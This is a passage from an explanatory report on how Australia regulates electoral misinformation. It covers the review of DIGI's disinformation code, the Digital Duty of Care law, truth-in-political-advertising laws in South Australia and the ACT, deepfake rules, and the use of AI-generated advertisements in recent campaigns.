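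Academics at UTS called the free speech concerns legitimate but overblown. They pointed out that platforms already restrict speech when they remove posts under their own rules, and that platform algorithms push misinformation to people who would not otherwise see it. In their view, regulation should hold companies accountable for how those systems operate instead of concentrating on removals. This answers part of the objection, but someone would still have to decide which claims count as misinformation to measure whether a company's systems spread them.

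### The 2025 review of the code

After the bill failed, DIGI began a review of the code and took submissions from 30 September to 3 November 2025. The main question was whether the code should drop misinformation and cover only disinformation. According to DIGI, Bose described the code as "foundational to our policy response" and the review as a way to keep it effective.

DIGI's discussion paper gave arguments for and against dropping misinformation from the code. The main argument for dropping it was that judging whether content is false is complex and subjective, especially on contested political questions. A platform can look for networks of fake accounts without deciding who is right about a policy. The paper also noted that the media, advertisers, influencers and politicians spread misinformation too, and that the code mostly does not cover them. In favour of keeping it, DIGI acknowledged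 that it can be difficult to tell misinformation from disinformation, and that a broad code is more flexible and makes companies more accountable.

In *Submission to the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation*, Notley, Park and colleagues (2025) opposed the change. They argued that intent is very hard to establish, particularly once a post has spread across several platforms, and that a false claim can do the same damage whether or not the person sharing it believes it.

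As evidence that the public wants companies to do more, they also cited a nationally representative survey in which 80% of adults said that someone needed to address misinformation on social media. Of those, 91% thought platforms should monitor, label and remove it, and 87% wanted laws requiring platforms to remove harmful misinformation. Only that 80% were asked the follow-up questions, so the 87% amounts to about 70% of all adults. That is still a large majority, although it is easier to agree that platforms should remove "misinformation" than to agree on which political claims qualify.

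UTS instead argued in its submission that platforms will continue to act against some misinformation whatever the code covers, so it is better for them to follow common standards than to act entirely at their own discretion. It also wanted the code to help users whose reports a company had failed to resolve, who currently have no further step to take. UTS urged DIGI to reject a proposal to make the committee that oversees the code's administration purely advisory, and wanted the committee to have paid public members appointed through an open process.

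The change would matter a great deal for misinformation about the electoral process. Suppose a woman mistakenly tells a large Facebook community group that polling places close at 8 pm, when they close at 6 pm. Her post can count as misinformation under the present code, so Meta must have safeguards against such posts and a way for users to report them. If DIGI dropped misinformation, the code would no longer require either. Meta could still remove the post under its own rules, and the AEC could still refer it to the company, but Meta could abandon those rules without breaching the code.

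The narrower code would also exclude some deliberate lies. The code defines disinformation by inauthentic behaviour, so it may not cover a man who knowingly posts the wrong closing time for the polls once, under his own name. Most of the debate has been about intent, but unless DIGI also rewrote the definition, the narrower code would depend on how a claim spread. A tool for reporting only disinformation would be much harder to use, because users can often recognise a false closing time but can rarely tell whether a coordinated network is behind it.

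DIGI's *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation Review* (2025) promised updates on next steps once submissions had closed. By early December 2026, more than a year later, DIGI does not appear to have published an outcome or a new version of the code. The December 2022 version therefore remains in place and still covers misinformation.

### The Digital Duty of Care

In late November 2026, Parliament passed a binding law on platform safety, the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill, which the House of Representatives had approved on 28 October. It requires internet companies to act against harmful content and features before anyone complains, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue, according to Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). It takes effect in a year.

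Reuters reported that the law replaces a patchwork of online codes of conduct. *FACT-CHECK* (2026), a briefing by the advocacy group National Secular Lobby, explains that these are the online safety codes. DIGI's disinformation code is separate from these codes.

The new duty probably does not cover false claims about elections. It mainly requires platforms to protect Australians from "seriously harmful material and conduct", as quoted in The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026). The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) organises its discussion of harm around seriously harmful material, harm to children and harmful design features, with no separate heading for elections or misinformation. The bill also excludes some "public interest material", which could protect political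 content. Threats against electoral staff might bring an accompanying false claim about voting under the duty, but a false polling time on its own probably would not be covered.

The law could still help researchers. The committee's report discusses schemes for giving them access to platform data, which Reset.Tech Australia lacked in 2023. Whether they could use that access to study electoral misinformation may depend on how closely the schemes are tied to the harms the law covers.

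## Deepfakes and the dispute over truth-in-political-advertising laws

On 14 October 2026 Jeff Pope, by then Electoral Commissioner, told a parliamentary committee on AI that the technology "amplifies and accelerates existing threats to electoral integrity". Committee members asked what the AEC could do about various hypothetical deepfakes. Pope explained that it could do nothing about most of them, according to The Queenslander's *'Biting heads off puppies'* (2026).

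### Three false messages and the rules that apply

Pope gave the example of a deepfake in which a senior government member tells people their ballot papers will count only if they number the boxes a particular way. Section 329 covers this. According to the AEC's *AI & elections* page, anyone who creates or shares the video could face criminal charges if it misleads voters during the election period. Signatories to the code need safeguards against such content but do not have to remove the video, and the code's exemptions for political advertising and party-authorised content could apply. In a South Australian state election, an advertisement like this would probably break both the state's truth-in-political-advertising law and its newer ban on deepfakes.

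Kate Chaney, an MP from Western Australia, asked about a deepfake of the prime minister giving a bag of cash to "someone dodgy". Pope said the AEC had no power to contain it, because the video would not mislead anyone about casting a vote. The AEC could act if the video lacked a required authorisation, but that requirement covers paid content and political participants, not every post by a private citizen. The video could count as misinformation under the code if it met the threshold for harm and neither exemption applied. South Australia bans such deepfakes in advertisements for its own elections, though an anonymous prank video might not count as an advertisement.

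A party can also mislead voters without AI, as in the earlier example of an authorised advertisement with a false claim about a rival's pension policy. Federal law allows such an advertisement and the code exempts it. In 2022 the conservative campaign group Advance ran advertisements with the slogan "CCP says Vote Labor", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. The AEC objected only to the tick on the pictured ballot paper, which implied that a tick was a valid vote, according to Farrell's *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws. Why doesn't everyone else?* (2026). Advance replaced the tick with a number. South Australia's law could apply to a state advertisement that falsely said a rival had promised to close a hospital.

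A federal ban on deepfakes would therefore not cover the pension advertisement, but a truth-in-political-advertising law would. Such a law might also cover the cash video if a court treated the video as a statement that the handover had happened.

### Section 113 and the ACT's version

Section 113 of South Australia's Electoral Act 1985 makes it an offence to authorise, cause or permit the publication of a misleading electoral advertisement. According to the Electoral Commission of South Australia's *Candidate Briefing Session (Townhall)* (2026), the advertisement must contain a statement that purports to be fact, and that statement must be inaccurate and misleading "to a material extent". The offence can cover leaflets, broadcast advertisements and campaigners' social media posts, but not opinions or newspaper articles.

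South Australia's Electoral Commissioner takes advice from the Crown Solicitor's Office, the state government's lawyers, before deciding whether to act. The commissioner can ask the advertiser to withdraw the advertisement and publish a retraction. The maximum fines are $5,000 for individuals and $25,000 for organisations, according to the Electoral Commission of South Australia. The Court of Disputed Returns can also void an election if it finds, on the balance of probabilities, that misleading advertising affected the result. The court had never done this when the Parliament of Australia's *Trust in the electoral system* examined the law after the 2022 federal election.

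In the 2022 state election, for example, Labor advertised that ambulance ramping, the time ambulances spend waiting outside hospitals with patients, was "worse than ever". The Liberals complained. Ramping had fallen from 2,868 hours in October 2021 to 1,522 in February 2022, so the commissioner applied the section and told Labor to withdraw the advertisement and publish a retraction. Many campaign claims are harder to check because no single official figure settles them.

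The commission received 122 complaints about misleading advertising in 2022, up from 38 in 2018. Farrell counts 63 in 2010, so the number has not risen steadily. The commissioner requested removal in only 12 of the 2022 cases, so staff spent much of their time on complaints that did not result in a removal request.

The ACT passed a similar law in August 2020, with fines of up to $8,000 for individuals and $40,500 for corporations. Its commissioner can ask for a retraction, apply to the Supreme Court for an order, or refer a case for prosecution. The law first applied to a general election in October 2024. *Submission to the Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election* (Ng, 2025) reports that the commissioner upheld one complaint. A Labor advertisement had attributed the statement that "women should definitely not be allowed abortions" to the Liberal deputy leader, Leanne Castley.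 Castley had taken a narrower position, opposing easy access to abortion on request.

### South Australia's rules on AI-generated advertisements

South Australia's *Electoral (Miscellaneous) Amendment Act 2024* added rules specific to AI. The Indian Sun's *Deepfakes and Robocalls outlawed ahead of SA's 2026 election* (2025) reported that the rules were in force by October 2025, five months before the state election.

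Section 115B prohibits distributing an AI-generated electoral advertisement that shows a real person doing something they did not do. Written consent from the person is a defence, but section 115C requires a label even with consent. In a video, the label must stay on screen throughout, and a voice must read it out for at least three seconds at the beginning or end. The commission's suggested wording is "This is a prescribed artificially generated electoral advertisement".

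The maximum fine under either section is $5,000 for an individual or $10,000 for an organisation. The commissioner can request withdrawal and a corrective statement. The Supreme Court can order both, but only if it is satisfied beyond reasonable doubt, a hard standard to meet during a campaign.

Unlike section 113, the ban applies even if the advertisement misleads no one. It has no exemption for satire, so an advertisement with an obviously fake video of a premier biting the head off a puppy (another of Chaney's examples) would break it. But the AI rules cover only content generated entirely by AI, or created or altered with technology listed in regulations. The commission's January 2026 briefing for candidates mentions only entirely AI-generated content. A campaign that used AI to change a few words in a genuine interview might therefore avoid both the ban and the label, even though voters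 could find that video more convincing.

The ban also applies to anyone who permits the distribution of a prohibited advertisement, so it could cover a platform. A defendant can avoid liability by proving that it had no part in the content and could not reasonably have known that the advertisement broke the ban. A platform would probably find this harder to prove after the commissioner had alerted it to the advertisement.

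### How campaigners say the laws work

Yee-Fui Ng, a law academic at Monash University, interviewed former premiers, party officials, electoral commissioners and others for a study commissioned by the Susan McKinnon Foundation. Ng found that party officials and lawyers in South Australia closely check the wording of advertisements before publication. The South Australian interviewees all said that the state's truth-in-political-advertising law had not discouraged legitimate speech or damaged the electoral commission's reputation for impartiality.

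Jay Weatherill, Labor premier from 2011 to 2018, said in an interview summarised in Ng's *Truth in Political Advertising Laws* that Labor's head office would not approve election material until it had a file of evidence for each claim. He said the main deterrent was embarrassment, because a party could lose a day of a four-week campaign to an adverse ruling.

Ng found signs that parties had also used complaints tactically in 2018 and 2022, for example by making several at once to distract an opponent. Weatherill described another tactic, in which a party that expects to lose a ruling delays it for as long as possible while looking for a trivial breach by its rival. Because the commissioner's findings treat small errors and serious lies alike, both parties then look equally dishonest. Ng recommends letting commissioners dismiss vexatious complaints.

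All the interviewees in the ACT supported the law, but the parties said they already checked advertisements carefully, so they had not changed how they did it. Their experience is therefore weak evidence that the law improves behaviour. The law also did not help Labor respond to anonymous letters falsely claiming that the government would demolish every house in a suburb. Anonymous deepfakes would pose the same problem, because a commissioner cannot ask an unknown person for a retraction.

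These interviews record what participants believe and do not show how many false claims the laws prevented. Weatherill and Mike Rann, another former premier who praised the South Australian law, also belong to the party that introduced it. The Canberra Liberals' support is more persuasive because their president, Nick Tyrrell, backed the ACT law despite criticising its delays and weak penalties.

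### The arguments over a federal law

Supporters argue that voters cannot make an informed choice if parties lie to them. The law professor George Williams told the electoral committee that businesses may not mislead their customers, yet politicians can "lie with impunity". The competition regulator replied that commercial claims are usually more precise, whereas political debate is largely about ideas and opinions. Limiting the law to statements of fact, as South Australia does, answers much of this objection. But such a law would not cover many scare campaigns, because a party can present its claim as a prediction about what its rival will do.

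The Australia Institute, which campaigns for truth-in-political-advertising laws, found after the 2022 election that 86% of Australians wanted them in place by the next election. Such broad support is hard to dismiss, but people who agree that parties should not lie may still disagree about which claims are lies. John Rau, a former attorney-general of South Australia, compared the idea to world peace, which few people oppose until they have to work out the details.

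Pope's main concern was that people might challenge the AEC's impartiality if it had to make more judgements about content. The AEC also counts the votes, so a party that lost both a ruling and an election might find it easier to persuade its supporters that the count was unfair. The experience of South Australia and the ACT is reassuring, but a federal election would probably bring more complaints and higher stakes. Parliament could protect the AEC by giving the job to a separate body, but that body would need its own staff and expertise.

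Another objection is that these laws may breach the implied freedom of political communication, which the High Court has found in the Constitution. Parliament may restrict this freedom if the law serves a legitimate purpose and is "reasonably appropriate and adapted" to that purpose. South Australia's Supreme Court upheld section 113 more than thirty years ago, but the High Court has developed the doctrine since then. In 2022 the legal academic Kieran Pender argued that laws regulating truth might burden the freedom unnecessarily.

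Pope warned that a complete ban on deepfakes might also breach the freedom, and raised the possibility of compulsory labels instead. Labels restrict speech less because the message can stay up. Section 113 also does not restrict most political speech. South Australia's deepfake ban looks more vulnerable to a challenge because it can prohibit satire that deceives nobody.

The practical objection is that rulings often come too late. Weatherill recalled that Labor complained about an opponent's claim on electricity prices roughly two months before an election and won a ruling the day before the vote. The Liberals ignored it. SBS's *SA parties chided for 'misleading' claims* appears to cover the same case. It reports that the commissioner found the Liberal leader, Steven Marshall, had misled voters about household savings. In the ACT, a party that complained three and a half weeks before the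 2024 election waited until the last day or two for a decision. Tyrrell also complained that an advertisement had run during the televised Australian football grand final, while the retraction appeared only on social media.

Supporters can reply that most of the benefit comes before publication, when parties drop claims they cannot prove. Ng also recommends clearer time limits for rulings, and South Australia's commissioner planned to double the number of staff investigating claims in 2026. However, faster rulings give the accused party less time to defend itself.

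### Federal attempts since 1983

Federal Parliament banned untrue electoral advertising in 1983 and repealed the ban the following year. In June 2023 the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters recommended that the government legislate again. Labor, the Greens and several independents had told the committee they supported a law. The Liberals and Nationals opposed it, noting that the government had not put forward a detailed proposal.

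The government introduced the Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill in November 2024, the same month it abandoned its misinformation bill. Parliament did not pass the electoral bill before the May 2025 election, so it lapsed.

The Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters' *Inquiry into the 2025 federal election* began in September 2025. Its interim report of June 2026 warned of an "assault on democracy", referring to behaviour at polling places rather than AI. According to The Southern Wire's *Electoral committee warns of 'assault on democracy'* (2026), the fourteen recommendations included tougher authorisation laws, so that voters could see who had funded an advertisement. The committee left generative AI to a final report due in November 2026, but in early December there was no public sign that it had tabled it.

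### DIGI's position

In its submission on the first misinformation bill, DIGI (2023) wanted the law to give priority to disinformation that seriously threatened elections and other democratic processes. It also wanted the bill to make clear that ACMA could not order companies to remove individual posts, and it said it was impossible for platforms to monitor the truth of everything their users publish.

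These recommendations concern how a regulator should supervise platforms. They do not show whether DIGI would support penalties for parties that publish false advertisements, liability for platforms that carry them, or compulsory labels on deepfakes. Google and Meta have their own disclosure rules for some political advertisements made with AI, but these company policies are not evidence of DIGI's view.

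### AI content in the 2025 and 2026 campaigns

Both Labor and the Coalition published deepfakes of their opponents before the 2025 federal election. Information Age reported during the campaign that there had been "very few examples" and that none appeared to break electoral law or platform rules. Since 3 February, TikTok had removed 99 accounts that it believed were impersonating Australian politicians, though they had not necessarily posted AI content. Neither is a count for the whole campaign.

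Voters were more worried than these reports might suggest. For *Artificial Intelligence, False Information, and Electoral Integrity Perceptions* (2025), Biddle, Chernykh and colleagues surveyed 3,608 adults shortly before the election and 3,720 just after it. Beforehand, 43.9% thought generative AI would make elections less fair and 10.5% thought it would make them fairer. Afterwards, nearly half reported that false information about candidates and parties had circulated online. That figure covers every kind of false information, so it does not measure exposure to deepfakes. People with these concerns tended to be less satisfied with democracy, but the survey cannot show which caused which.

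By late 2026, parties were using AI more openly in state politics. In Victoria, the Liberals ran deepfake advertisements based on rumours that the Labor premier, Ben Carroll, sometimes napped during the working day, according to *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026), an opinion piece in The Point, an Australia Institute outlet. Labor's Halloween-themed advertisement showed the Liberal and One Nation leaders threatening to "Americanise" health care. One Nation opened its campaign with an AI-generated montage about racial minorities. Dib (2026) described the montage as part of a disturbing display of political extremism in *Inside One Nation's Extreme, AI-Fuelled Campaign Launch*.

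If AI had generated these advertisements entirely, South Australia's ban would have covered the Liberal and Labor ones, because they depicted real politicians, apparently without their consent. The ban would not have covered a montage of invented people, although the montage would have needed a label if One Nation used it as an electoral advertisement. A label would show viewers that the footage was artificial, but it would do little to counter racist stereotypes or the rumour that Carroll napped at work.

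The day before South Australia voted in March 2026, Farrell knew of no reported complaint or retraction under section 113 during the campaign. The law may have deterred false advertisements, but complaints are not always public and the campaign had not quite ended. The contrast with Victoria gives some support for deterrence, though the two states also had different parties, leaders and issues.

The New South Wales parliament debated a truth-in-political-advertising law in November 2026, ahead of the state election due in March 2027, after more than 31,500 people signed a petition. Neither the Labor government nor the Coalition opposition committed to introducing one, according to The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026).
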